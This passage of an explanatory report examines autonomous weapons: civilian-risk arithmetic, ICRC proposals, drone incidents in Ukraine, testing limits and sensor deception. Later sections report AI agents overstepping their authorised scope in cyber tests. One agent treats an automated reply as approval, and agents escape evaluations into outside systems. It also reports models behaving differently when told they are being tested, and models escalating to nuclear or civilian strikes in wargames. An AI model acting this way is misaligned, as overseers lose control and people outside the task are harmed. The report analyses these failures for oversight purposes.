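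The chance that nobody enters in one hour is 0.95. The chance that nobody enters in two hours is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. In general, if q is the hourly chance that somebody enters, the chance that the scout's report has become false after t hours is

**1 − (1 − q)^t.**

Doubling the sides of the square to two kilometres quadruples its area and doubles the length of its boundary. We assume that twice as many people are then likely to walk in.

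| Time since the scout's report | Square with 1 km sides | Square with 2 km sides |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| 1 hour | 5% | 10% |
| 6 hours | 26% | 46% |
| 24 hours | 71% | 91% |
| 3 days | 98% | 99.9% |

If the commander accepts a 1% chance that a civilian has entered, he can leave the weapon active for about 12 minutes in the smaller square or 6 minutes in the larger one before he needs a new report.

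A civilian who enters will not necessarily be killed. If the target profile is so narrow that the weapon would attack only one civilian in 50, and only one civilian enters at a time, the chance that it attacks a civilian in the smaller square is about 2.4% over a whole day. With a narrow profile, the weapon can therefore run for much longer at the same risk of attacking a civilian. A narrow profile does not protect a civilian who is walking past a real target when the weapon hits it.

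The calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that civilians arrive independently of one another and of the war. If fighting reaches a nearby village after three hours and families start to flee, the hourly chance might jump from 5% to 50%. The chance that somebody has entered by the sixth hour would then be 89% instead of 26%. A time limit based on a quiet day would be too long in these conditions, so the weapon would also need an order to stop when the fighting moved, and a way to receive it.

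### Whether existing law is enough

The ICRC wants a new treaty that would impose these limits and ban autonomous weapon systems that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Governments that oppose new law, including Russia and the United States, have argued in the UN talks that the existing law of armed conflict is sufficient. The ICRC says that existing law applies to every kind of weapon and already prohibits using one whose effects its user cannot foresee, which it compares to firing blindly. A government can reasonably ask what a treaty would add, if a commander who activates such a weapon is already breaking the law.

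The American legal scholar Michael Schmitt argued in 2013 that the people who deploy these weapons remain responsible for them. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, rejects this view, arguing that operators cannot verify what a drone saw or attacked when jamming has cut their link with it. But a defender of existing law could answer that the duty to verify the target already bars the operator from launching the drone.

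The ICRC replies that states disagree about which limits existing law requires, and that a treaty would settle this. That is a good argument for writing down limits that most lawyers already accept. It does less to justify two of the ICRC's proposals, which go further than the law clearly does:

- **No civilians present.** Existing law allows attacks that cause proportionate civilian harm. An autonomous weapon system that attacks only tanks might kill fewer villagers than an artillery barrage on the same tanks, and this rule would forbid it. The ICRC has a partial answer, since the law may require a commander to use a weapon that lets a person intervene if one is available and would cause less harm. Sometimes the only alternative is the artillery.
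- **No attacks on people.** The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such attacks would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It does not claim that they would always be unlawful.

The case for the ban on attacking people is the stronger of the two. A commander can reduce the risk to civilians by choosing a smaller area or a shorter time, but neither protects a soldier who is trying to surrender.

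A government can put any of these limits into its own rules of engagement without waiting for a treaty. But it can also remove them, and they do not bind its enemies.

### The test near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026 New Scientist reported that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers about two years earlier. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, speaking at an event organised by the Ukrainian embassy. According to *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, an account of the report by the Ukrainian news site Главком, a unit sent ten quadcopters to a section of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. The drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator" mode and attacked whatever their software recognised as a target. The operators had no video and could not intervene. "We just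 launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted by Tom's Hardware.

The evidence for this is thin. Kokhanovskyy said he was not present at the test, according to Головне в Україні's *Без оператора і без зв’язку*. There is no video of the attack. The unit later sent piloted drones to look, and concluded from what they found that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Such a survey could show that the men were dead, but not whether they had been wounded or trying to surrender when the drones found them. On an active front, something else might have killed them. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the story as unconfirmed. The account is plausible, since the technology was available and Kokhanovskyy was describing something his own government forbids, but he makes drones and may benefit from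 the attention.

If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the test met some of the ICRC's limits. The unit had chosen an area, the number of drones capped the number of strikes, and the quadcopters' short battery life limited how long the test could last. There may have been few civilians so close to the front, though his published remarks do not mention any check for them.

The drones attacked people as well as vehicles, so the unit had not limited them to a safe type of target. Nobody has reported that the drones could recognise someone who was surrendering or wounded. International law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, and a commander who expects everything in an area to be dead is close to describing that. The ICRC warns that using such weapons in swarms could break this rule.

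Ukraine's defence ministry requires a person to identify and confirm the target, and Kokhanovskyy said this was why nobody had used the method more widely. He also said officials and companies were discussing whether to relax the requirement.

### The Zaporizhzhia fuel station

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had been operating autonomously, and Meduza (2026), a Russian news site in exile, summarised the newspaper's evidence. Ukrainian investigators said the drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. About six flew together, and none transmitted a radio signal. The investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones, of a type that costs a few hundred dollars.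 They said one computer contained images of the terrain for navigation, and code showing what kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack.

They believe an operator sent each drone to a particular place, such as the petrol station, and its software then looked for something to hit there, such as propane tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the drone that killed the three people failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks.

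This incident is better established than the one near Bakhmut. The deaths are not in doubt, reporters saw the wreckage of two of the drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own. But the claim that the fatal drone was autonomous comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country is at war with Russia. The wreckage of that drone does not appear in the New York Times article, and secondary accounts differ on whether investigators found a computer in it or only in other drones. The best evidence of autonomy is the missing antennas, since nobody could have steered the drones by radio without them.

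How much the software decided is also debatable. The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it can lock on to a target that a person has already chosen. The operator chose the petrol station and the software chose where to hit it, so the software selected the target only if the target was a propane tank rather than the station. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called this the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an autonomous system. Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας* notes that she has also written that the technology is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation.

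The attack was narrower than the test near Bakhmut in area, time, target type and number of strikes. Each drone had one destination, one kind of object to find there and one warhead. But the destination was a petrol station in an inhabited city, and without a link to the drones nobody could call them off. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths, given that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". The operators also selected the petrol station, and anyone who sends explosives to its gas tanks can expect to kill the people there.

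A petrol station is normally a civilian object. It can become a military objective if it supplies an army and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage, but nothing in the reports indicates that this one had. Whoever chose the target should have determined whether it was a military objective, and weighed the likely deaths, before the launch. Better software might have steered the drone around the building, but the drone would then have blown up the propane tanks with people nearby.

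## Testing whether a system keeps to its rules

Once an autonomous weapon system is out of contact, nobody can check its individual strikes, so its users have to rely on evidence gathered before launch, mostly from tests. Engineers can test the encoded rules separately as software, or run trials of the whole weapon with its sensors.

### What a clean record shows

The seven conditions in the drone's three invented rules gave 128 combinations. Each additional condition doubles the number, so 20 conditions give 2^20, or 1,048,576 combinations. A computer that checked one combination a second would finish in about 12 days, and real software is much faster. A team staging ten field trials a day would need 287 years to test them all.

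Engineers can check every combination of conditions in software, but they can only test a sample of the situations in which those conditions arise. To apply the condition "near a protected site", for example, the weapon may have to locate a clinic in rain, smoke or darkness, or one with a tarpaulin over its roof.

Let p be the share of engagements in which the weapon breaks its rules. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is

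**(1 − p)^n.**

If a weapon fails on average once in 1,000 engagements, it has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If it fails more often, a clean record is even less likely. After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the weapon fails less than about once in 1,000 engagements of the kind they tested. For other numbers of trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

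| Independent trials without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A rate of 1 in 1,000 may still be far too high. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 sorties in 2003, or roughly 1 in 20,000. If each sortie counts as one trial, a weapon that failed once in 1,000 trials would have shot down about 41 friendly aircraft. To demonstrate a rate as low as Patriot's, testers would need about 61,000 trials without a failure.

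A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1 in 630. Engineers will probably fix the fault, but that produces a different system, so strictly they should start counting trials again.

The trials also have to be independent. If a team builds 30 scenarios and runs each one 100 times with little variation, it has 3,000 results but may have learned little more than it would have from 30 trials.

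The hardest requirement is that test conditions resemble those of the war. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in the desert. Training on varied terrain may not prevent this. If engineers test a weapon only in temperate Europe and keep adjusting it until it does well there, it may get worse in places it was trained for but never tested in. Such failures are hard to detect because nobody can fully see what the model bases its classifications on.

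Suppose a weapon fails once in 1,000 engagements in the terrain where engineers tested it, but once in 20 in the desert. If one engagement in ten takes place in the desert, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%, nearly six times the rate in the tested terrain.

### Wrong rule or wrong recognition

When a weapon hits the wrong target in a trial, the testers have to find out what to fix. The rule may not express what the commander meant, or the weapon may have applied a good rule but misidentified the target.

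| | The sensors and software identify everything correctly | They get something wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The rule expresses the commander's intention | The right result | A milk lorry counts as an army truck, and the weapon attacks it |
| The rule does not | The weapon stays 200 metres from the clinic but uses a bomb that reaches 600 metres | The two errors may add up or hide each other |

The Patriot computer's criteria for missiles, which an aircraft coming in to land could meet, were an error in the rule.

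Testers can check separately whether the program applies the rule as intended and whether it recognizes objects correctly. To test the rule, they give the program correct facts and ask the commander and his lawyer whether they agree with the result. To test recognition, they show the sensors known objects and count how many the system mislabels. Engineers can automate most of the second test, but the first needs the people whose intentions the rule is meant to express.

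Testing only the complete weapon can conceal two errors that offset each other. Suppose the software fails to detect a clinic and also fails to recognise the hostile truck parked beside it. The weapon holds fire, and the testers record a pass. When engineers improve its recognition of trucks, it will start firing at hostile trucks beside clinics.

### Deceiving the sensors

An enemy can deliberately cause recognition errors. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, by the researcher Ayeza Areej, lists camouflage, deception and electronic warfare among the ways to distort what an AI system observes. Additional Protocol I treats camouflage and decoys as lawful ruses, so a weapon's designers have to expect them.

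Suppose a loitering weapon is allowed to attack enemy air-defence radars in a certain area and identifies them by their signal. The enemy puts a cheap transmitter on the roof of a bus to copy that signal. The signal matches, the bus is inside the area, and no site on the no-strike list is nearby, so the weapon destroys the bus without breaking its rule. An investigator who read only the log would find that every condition was met.

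Deception can also make a target look harmless. A tank under a farmer's netting may go unnoticed, in which case the attacker misses a target but doesn't kill a bystander.

How hard a weapon is to deceive depends partly on whether it fires by default at aircraft it cannot identify. Under a weapons control status of "free", an enemy can get a friendly aircraft shot down just by jamming its transponder reply. Under "tight", the enemy also has to make the aircraft look hostile, which is usually harder.

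Designers can make deception harder still by requiring several independent signs of a radar, such as its signal, the heat of its generator and the shape of its antenna, because the enemy then has to fake all three. But if each sensor detects a real radar 90% of the time, and they miss independently, all three will detect it only 73% of the time.

Random trials are a poor way to find such weaknesses. If just one of the 1,048,576 combinations makes the weapon attack the wrong target, 3,000 different combinations chosen at random have a 0.3% chance of including it. An enemy who discovers that combination can present it every time. The failure rate from the trials then no longer applies, because it is valid only if nobody is choosing situations to make the weapon fail.

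Armed forces can test a weapon by hiring people to play the enemy and look for ways to trick it. If they find none, that shows only that they failed with the time and equipment they had. Soldiers fall for decoys too, but when one does, another may notice the mistake, for example by seeing children get off a bus that was taken for a target. Every copy of a weapon running the same software is likely to make the same mistake until engineers correct it.

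### Changing the rules after launch

Soldiers receive changes to their rules of engagement by message. They can miss a message, as the gunship crew at Kunduz missed the no-strike list, but they may still hear about a ceasefire on the radio or wonder why the other side has stopped shooting. A weapon that has lost contact keeps the rules it had at launch unless its designers have provided otherwise.

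| What happens when contact is lost | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon keeps its last rules | The mission continues | It may attack after a ceasefire, or attack a group that is no longer hostile |
| Its authority to fire expires at a set time | An outdated rule can do harm only until then | Its authority may run out while the ship it protects is under attack |
| It falls back to stricter rules | It makes fewer wrongful attacks if the commander has tightened the rules | It passes up lawful targets, and someone has to decide in advance what counts as stricter |
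| It returns to base | It leaves the area where the rules may have changed | It abandons whoever it was protecting, may cross airspace that has since closed, and may lead the enemy to the base |

An enemy can exploit the last two options by jamming the link, which disarms the weapon or sends it home. If the weapon's authority instead expires at a fixed time, jamming doesn't help the enemy until then, when it can block the message that would renew the authority.

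It can also be hard to tell which of two rules is stricter. For example, a designer might choose "fire only in self-defence" as the fallback. The weapon would then be allowed to fire on fewer occasions, but there might be fewer limits on the harm it causes, because commanders' limits on civilian casualties generally don't apply to self-defence.

The best option depends on what the weapon protects. A drone searching for radars can usually return to base, because the radars will probably still be there tomorrow. A gun that is a ship's last defence against missiles should probably keep its rules, since it fires only at things about to hit the ship. The chip proposed by Blycha and colleagues would combine the first option with an expiry time.

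Even when a change to the rules reaches the weapon, earlier tests may not cover it. Moving the boundary of Area Red alters a stored map, and software can recheck the rules quickly. But an order to spare ambulances that carry no emblem requires a distinction that nobody has tested the sensors on. The new condition also doubles the number of combinations from 1,048,576 to 2,097,152, which software can handle more easily than field trials can.

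An army could test a set of optional rules before the war. Ten rules, each either on or off, give 1,024 possible combinations. A commander could switch between combinations without waiting for new tests, but could not impose a rule outside the set.

Some systems keep learning in use, so they change without anyone sending them an update. Areej distinguishes these from static systems, which learn from a fixed set of data. Certification shows that a weapon met requirements at a particular time, so it becomes weaker evidence as the weapon keeps learning. Commanders could switch off the learning during an operation, but the weapon would then not adapt to an enemy who changed tactics.

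### Language models in simulated wars

A large language model can take its rules in ordinary language. If a commander wants to keep fire 300 metres from clinics instead of 200, someone can edit a sentence without an engineer translating it into logic. Armed forces are testing these models mainly for planning. Kekatos and colleagues cite the US Defense Department's Thunderforge programme, which uses agents built on language models to develop campaigns, compare courses of action and allocate resources.

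Nobody can list every combination of conditions that a system accepting free text might face, so researchers place models in invented crises and count the actions they take. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had models play the leaders of eight countries and scored how far they escalated. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), several of Rivera's models tended to escalate, while Lamparth's were significantly more aggressive than the experts and sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

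In Payne's experiment, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers, two models at a time. Each pair played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action in secret. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

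| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached the threat of a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each percentage is based on 14 appearances, so one game changes it by seven points. Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, but it had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini chose all-out war once. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

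GPT-5.2's results depended heavily on the test conditions. It reached tactical nuclear use in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it fairly restrained. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

These results show what the models tended to do when they were free to choose. They do not measure obedience, because nuclear weapons were among the permitted options.

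*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted Rivera's method to study targeting. In each simulation, one model controlled six countries for 14 turns, with up to three actions per country per turn. The menu of 30 actions included strikes on military targets, on infrastructure with both military and civilian uses, and on purely civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp. The researchers ran 30 simulations with each of three models.

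| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average number of such strikes |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 |

A simulation could contain up to 252 actions. Even LLaMA-3.1's strikes on civilian targets made up only about 1.4% of that maximum, but most of its simulations included at least one. Expected civilian deaths per strike on civilian or dual-use targets also rose during the crises, from about 17 in the first four turns to 28 in the last five, so a short test would have missed much of the increase.

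A simple rule applied outside the model could have stopped all the strikes on civilian targets. According to leaked documents and testimony that the study cites, American commanders in the 2003 invasion of Iraq needed approval from the Defense Secretary or the President for any strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians. The estimates for the simulation's purely civilian targets ranged from 64 to 221 deaths, so a separate program with the 2003 limit would have referred every one of them to a person. But it would have allowed an attack on a small clinic with ten patients, which would be just as unlawful.

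### Knowing the rules and applying them

Models do much better when asked directly about the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises a test in which eight models received 322 requests for help with overt, easily recognised violations of the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of the requests, and the best refused over 98%.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American texts about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. One question asks whether force in self-defence may exceed the attacker's, which the American rules allow within limits. Average scores ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%. Guessing would score about 33%, since each question had three options.

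GPT-4o was among the best in both tests, but it attacked a civilian target in about a third of the *Red Lines* simulations, where nobody asked whether the attack was lawful. A model can correctly answer a question about a rule and still fail to apply the rule during another task. This limits the value of written examinations for both models and soldiers. Johns and colleagues themselves say that a strong score does not show that a model is ready to act autonomously.

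*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a practical test. It gave nine models 136 scenarios from real wars since 1945, with the names removed, and asked for a plan. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law of war in 92% of cases where a legal limit applied, and the small model Llama-3.2-3B did so in 31%. Asking models to reason before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

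Two other results bear on problems that weapons designers already face:

- False information did more damage than missing information. With 40% of the details missing, Claude Opus 4.6's score for the quality of its decisions fell from 0.84 to 0.74. With conflicting reports in place of 40% of the details, it fell to 0.48. The models tended to pick one report and ignore the contradiction.
- Compressing a model to fit on a small computer weakened its compliance. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 31% to 7.5%. An army that tests the full version and then fields a compressed one has tested a different system.

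On a laptop, the small models also took an average of 17 to 31 seconds to reach a decision, which is too slow for a destroyer captain who has 9 to 15 seconds to decide.

Three language models, all among the nine models being tested, graded the plans using checklists that military lawyers had written. On 27 scenarios, models using these checklists agreed with human experts 89% of the time on average. The difference between 92% and 31% is too large for grading errors to explain, but differences of a few points between the best models may mean little.

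A plan can sound lawful when it is not, as one published answer from DeepSeek-V3.2 shows. The task was to plan how a government force would reopen a road overlooked by a rebel-held building, with a crowded maternity hospital behind it. The plan included a discussion of proportionality and ruled out tank fire at the building in case it collapsed on the hospital. But it also called for snipers to shoot at fuel cans on the rebels' vehicles. Li and colleagues point out that some of these vehicles were in the courtyard next to the hospital, where an explosion could have killed the patients.

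The model also generated its own rules of engagement, which required its snipers to identify a hostile act before firing. Li and colleagues criticised this requirement as too restrictive for exhausted troops in a dust storm. But the scenario set no rules of engagement, so the model had none to follow.

A direct test would give a model the rules for a particular mission and count how often its decisions to fire followed them. No results from such a test seem to be public. Kekatos and colleagues do include rules of engagement among the written obligations that their monitoring software is meant to enforce.

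The nearest equivalent is a test of guarding a site in *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026), in which models received ten commands to carry out under written policies. Some models responded to events at the east gate by moving several of their monitoring agents there. This satisfied the request but left other gates uncovered, which broke the policy. One small model, Gemma-2B, made no such mistakes, but ten successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

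A good test of obedience would run each scenario more than once, changing only the rules. If a model fires at an unidentified aircraft under both "free" and "tight", it is not following the weapons control status. If it holds fire under both, it may just be cautious. A single run under "tight" could not distinguish that caution from obedience.

### Models that know about the test

Tests are less useful if a system behaves differently while someone is testing it. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He varied the likely success, public support, casualties and cost, and collected 12,800 answers. For half of the answers, he added one sentence at the beginning of the prompt: "You are tested for alignment with human values."

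The sentence reduced average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models gave lower scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 26.8 to nearly zero. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 models' answers without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12 models' answers when it was included. This was mainly because success and public support affected the answers less. The evidence that civilian casualties affected them more was uncertain.

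Chupilkin does not claim that the models were being deceptive, and the experiment did not test whether they could recognise an evaluation without being told. Starting a war is also a different decision from firing a weapon under orders. But the result is a problem for the failure-rate calculation. If a model keeps to its rules in 3,000 trials because the instructions reveal that they are trials, the limit of 1 in 1,000 may not hold in a war. Testers can reduce this problem by removing such hints and comparing the results with and without them.

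### Agents that exceed their authority

Companies have started to use language models as AI agents, giving them computer tools and letting them work on a task for hours. An agent's instructions often set a scope, which limits the systems it may touch. This scope resembles the "where" and "whom" of a rule of engagement, and there is evidence from 2026 of how well agents keep to it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on simulated security work before its release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often models completed an attack on software outside their scope. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants harmful code in software that others use.

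| Model | Runs with a completed attack outside the scope |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

The percentages are consistent with 48 runs per model. If that number is right, GPT-5.5 could have a true violation rate of up to 6% despite committing no violations in the test.

AISI then reworded the instructions to allow work only on a list of local systems, but GPT-6 Astra still sometimes completed an attack on simulated internet targets. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model's outputs justified this on the grounds that the attack was harmless or that nothing had forbidden it. The second justification assumes default permission, although the reworded instructions were close to default prohibition.

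The model often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A rule that requires a superior's approval does little to constrain an agent that can decide what counts as approval. Arkin's two-person override would instead have the software check coded authorisations before releasing a blocked attack.

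The figures come from tests in which AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks. AISI warns that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs that it was in a simulation, but thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside one.

OpenAI has also had this problem in its own tests. In September it shelved the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

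AISI's published result for GPT-6.2 Astra measures the model's ability, not whether it obeys rules. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model took control of a well-protected simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The network was the assigned target, so breaking in did not exceed any limit. A misconfigured router also gave the models an easier starting position than AISI had intended.

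### What cyber tests imply for weapons

Most autonomous weapons do not contain a language model, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often they would fire outside their rules. A Phalanx gun compares a track with fixed criteria and cannot look for another way to achieve its goal when a rule gets in the way. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, had many tools, a long task and many chances to go beyond it. Weapons like Phalanx are much more likely to fail because of a badly drafted rule or a false signal.

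The cyber results are more relevant if an armed force lets a language-model agent plan strikes or assign targets to drones. In those tests, agents sometimes exceeded a written limit while pursuing their task, even when the limit was reworded more clearly. The newest of the three models exceeded its scope most often, so an armed force cannot assume that a more capable model will be more obedient, though three models from one company are too few to establish a trend.

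This strengthens the case for putting the limits in a separate program that the agent cannot change, as Kekatos and colleagues do. Such a program can block a strike outside the permitted area however the agent interprets its orders. It would not stop a strike inside the area on people the agent had misidentified.

Tests can also do harm. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got into three organisations' systems during evaluations, because someone had left a test environment connected to the internet. An army testing an armed agent could similarly leave a radio link open or set a map boundary wrongly, so it should load dummy warheads until the agent has passed.

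## Who approves a machine's rules and who answers for its errors

Tests can show how often a weapon breaks its rules, but people have to choose the rules and decide whether that rate is acceptable. The soldier and his commanders make most of these decisions when the weapon is a rifle, whereas people who will never see the battlefield make many of them for an autonomous weapon system, sometimes years in advance.

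### The decisions behind one attack

Suppose a drone searches Area Red and destroys a truck under the hypothetical Rule 1, which requires at least 95% certainty that the vehicle is hostile. At least six people shaped that attack.

| Person | What this person decides |
|---|---|
| Designer | Which sensor readings count as a hostile truck, and what the drone does if a reading is missing |
| Tester | Which conditions to try, and what counts as a failure |
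| Legal reviewer | Whether the law allows the weapon in its intended use |
| Approving official | Whether the test results and safeguards are good enough |
| Commander | Which force is hostile, where Area Red is and how long the drone may search |
| Operator | Whether to launch the drone now, with these settings |

Only the commander's decisions look like rules of engagement. They come from a competent authority, they apply to a particular operation, and he can change them at short notice. But the designer's 95% threshold has the same effect as an order, because at 99% the drone would not attack some of the trucks it now attacks. So did the Patriot computer's criteria for identifying missiles, which a British Tornado jet met.

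An engineer has no authority to give orders to a force. The figure gains the authority of an order when officials approve the weapon, whether or not they noticed the figure. If the commander cannot change it afterwards, the officials have in effect set a rule of engagement for every operation that uses the drone. A legal reviewer can do the same by making approval conditional, for example on using the drone only at sea. Testers supply evidence and don't normally set rules. An operator sets a rule if he loads the conditions for firing himself, as the crew of an Aegis ship does.

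Designers could leave the figure blank for the commander to fill in, as the Sanremo rules do with the area. He would then be responsible for it in fact as well as in name. But testers would have to try the drone at each setting he might choose, and he would need to know how many more trucks would escape if he set the figure at 99%.

### Rules for operators and rules for weapons

Boddens Hosang expects armed forces to move to separate rules for each type of weapon. One such rule might read, "This drone may search for vehicles only in (SPECIFY area), for no more than (SPECIFY) minutes." It would cover what a commander can still control when nobody is deciding each shot, and a lawyer could compare it directly with the drone's settings.

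The change would be smaller than it sounds, since the Sanremo compendium already has separate series of rules for artillery and cluster munitions. The main objection is that staff would have to keep rules for each weapon, version and setting. One drone may need different rules over a desert and over a port, and a software update can change what it attacks without changing its name. A rule for the drone also doesn't cover when the operator should refuse to launch it, so armed forces would probably need rules for both the weapon and its operator.

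The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, has published a proposal to use rules of engagement to govern military AI more generally. The idea is attractive because every armed force already has staff who write such rules and commanders who enforce them.

A government can loosen rules of engagement as easily as it tightens them, and neither its own public nor an opponent can tell that it has. By the time a commander receives the rules for an operation, engineers have already chosen the weapon's training data and target profile. If its sensor cannot distinguish an ambulance from a lorry, the rules can only forbid people to use it where there are ambulances. Rules of engagement are therefore a good way to control where and when forces use a weapon, but somebody has to control its design earlier.

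### Directive 3000.09

In the United States, that earlier control comes mainly from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central requirement is that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. For a gun like Phalanx, the judgement may consist of deciding when to switch on automatic mode.

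The people who use the weapons must follow the applicable rules of engagement, but officials also consider the rules earlier, when they decide whether to approve a weapon. Since nobody can know the rules for a future war, these officials check the weapon against rules that are "applicable or reasonably expected to be applicable". They also check that it can keep to its commander's limits on time and area.

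Autonomous weapon systems go through senior review twice, before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applies. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the system both times. The under secretary for research must also approve it at the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. In the first review, the officials must verify that the system's design and intended use, including the rules it follows to choose and engage targets (its "target selection and engagement logic"), account for the risk to people and things that are not targets. Each stage also includes a legal review, and a monitoring regime must be in place by the second.

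Several kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised systems that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against objects such as missiles
- supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against objects
- systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

Mines fall outside the directive altogether, as do unguided munitions and cyber weapons.

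A weapon is semi-autonomous if the operator selects the particular target or group it attacks, such as one formation of tanks, and autonomous if the operator selects only a type of tank. The drone in Area Red looks for any truck of the hostile force, so it would need the senior review. It would not need that review if it could attack only one convoy that the operator had picked out.

Approval also limits the commander. He can shrink Area Red by sending a message, but the drone needs a new review before he can use it against a substantially different set of targets or in a substantially different environment, such as a town if it was approved for the desert. In an urgent case, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review.

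The directive states that reducing failures to acceptable levels does not mean "never engaging targets", so a program that avoids all risk by never firing would not meet the standard. The directive allows some risk, and the officials who sign have to decide how much is acceptable.

### The new version that has not appeared

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, giving the Defense Secretary 90 days to revise the 2023 directive. The revision was due by 3 September, but as of early December no new version appears to be public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the text without publishing it. Outsiders cannot say what has changed, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to the policy.

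The memorandum gives some idea of what the president wanted. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", but also for testing and for systems that people can control. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when needed, a definition that would not require anyone to approve an attack beforehand. The memorandum also states that commanders remain accountable, but that passage concerns free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, and does not cover a weapon that hits the wrong target.

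Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum (Gallego, 2026). He feared that a hasty revision would lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that if an American weapon kills civilians in a country that hosts American forces, that country's government may close the bases. An enemy could therefore gain more by tricking the weapon into killing civilians than by shooting it down.

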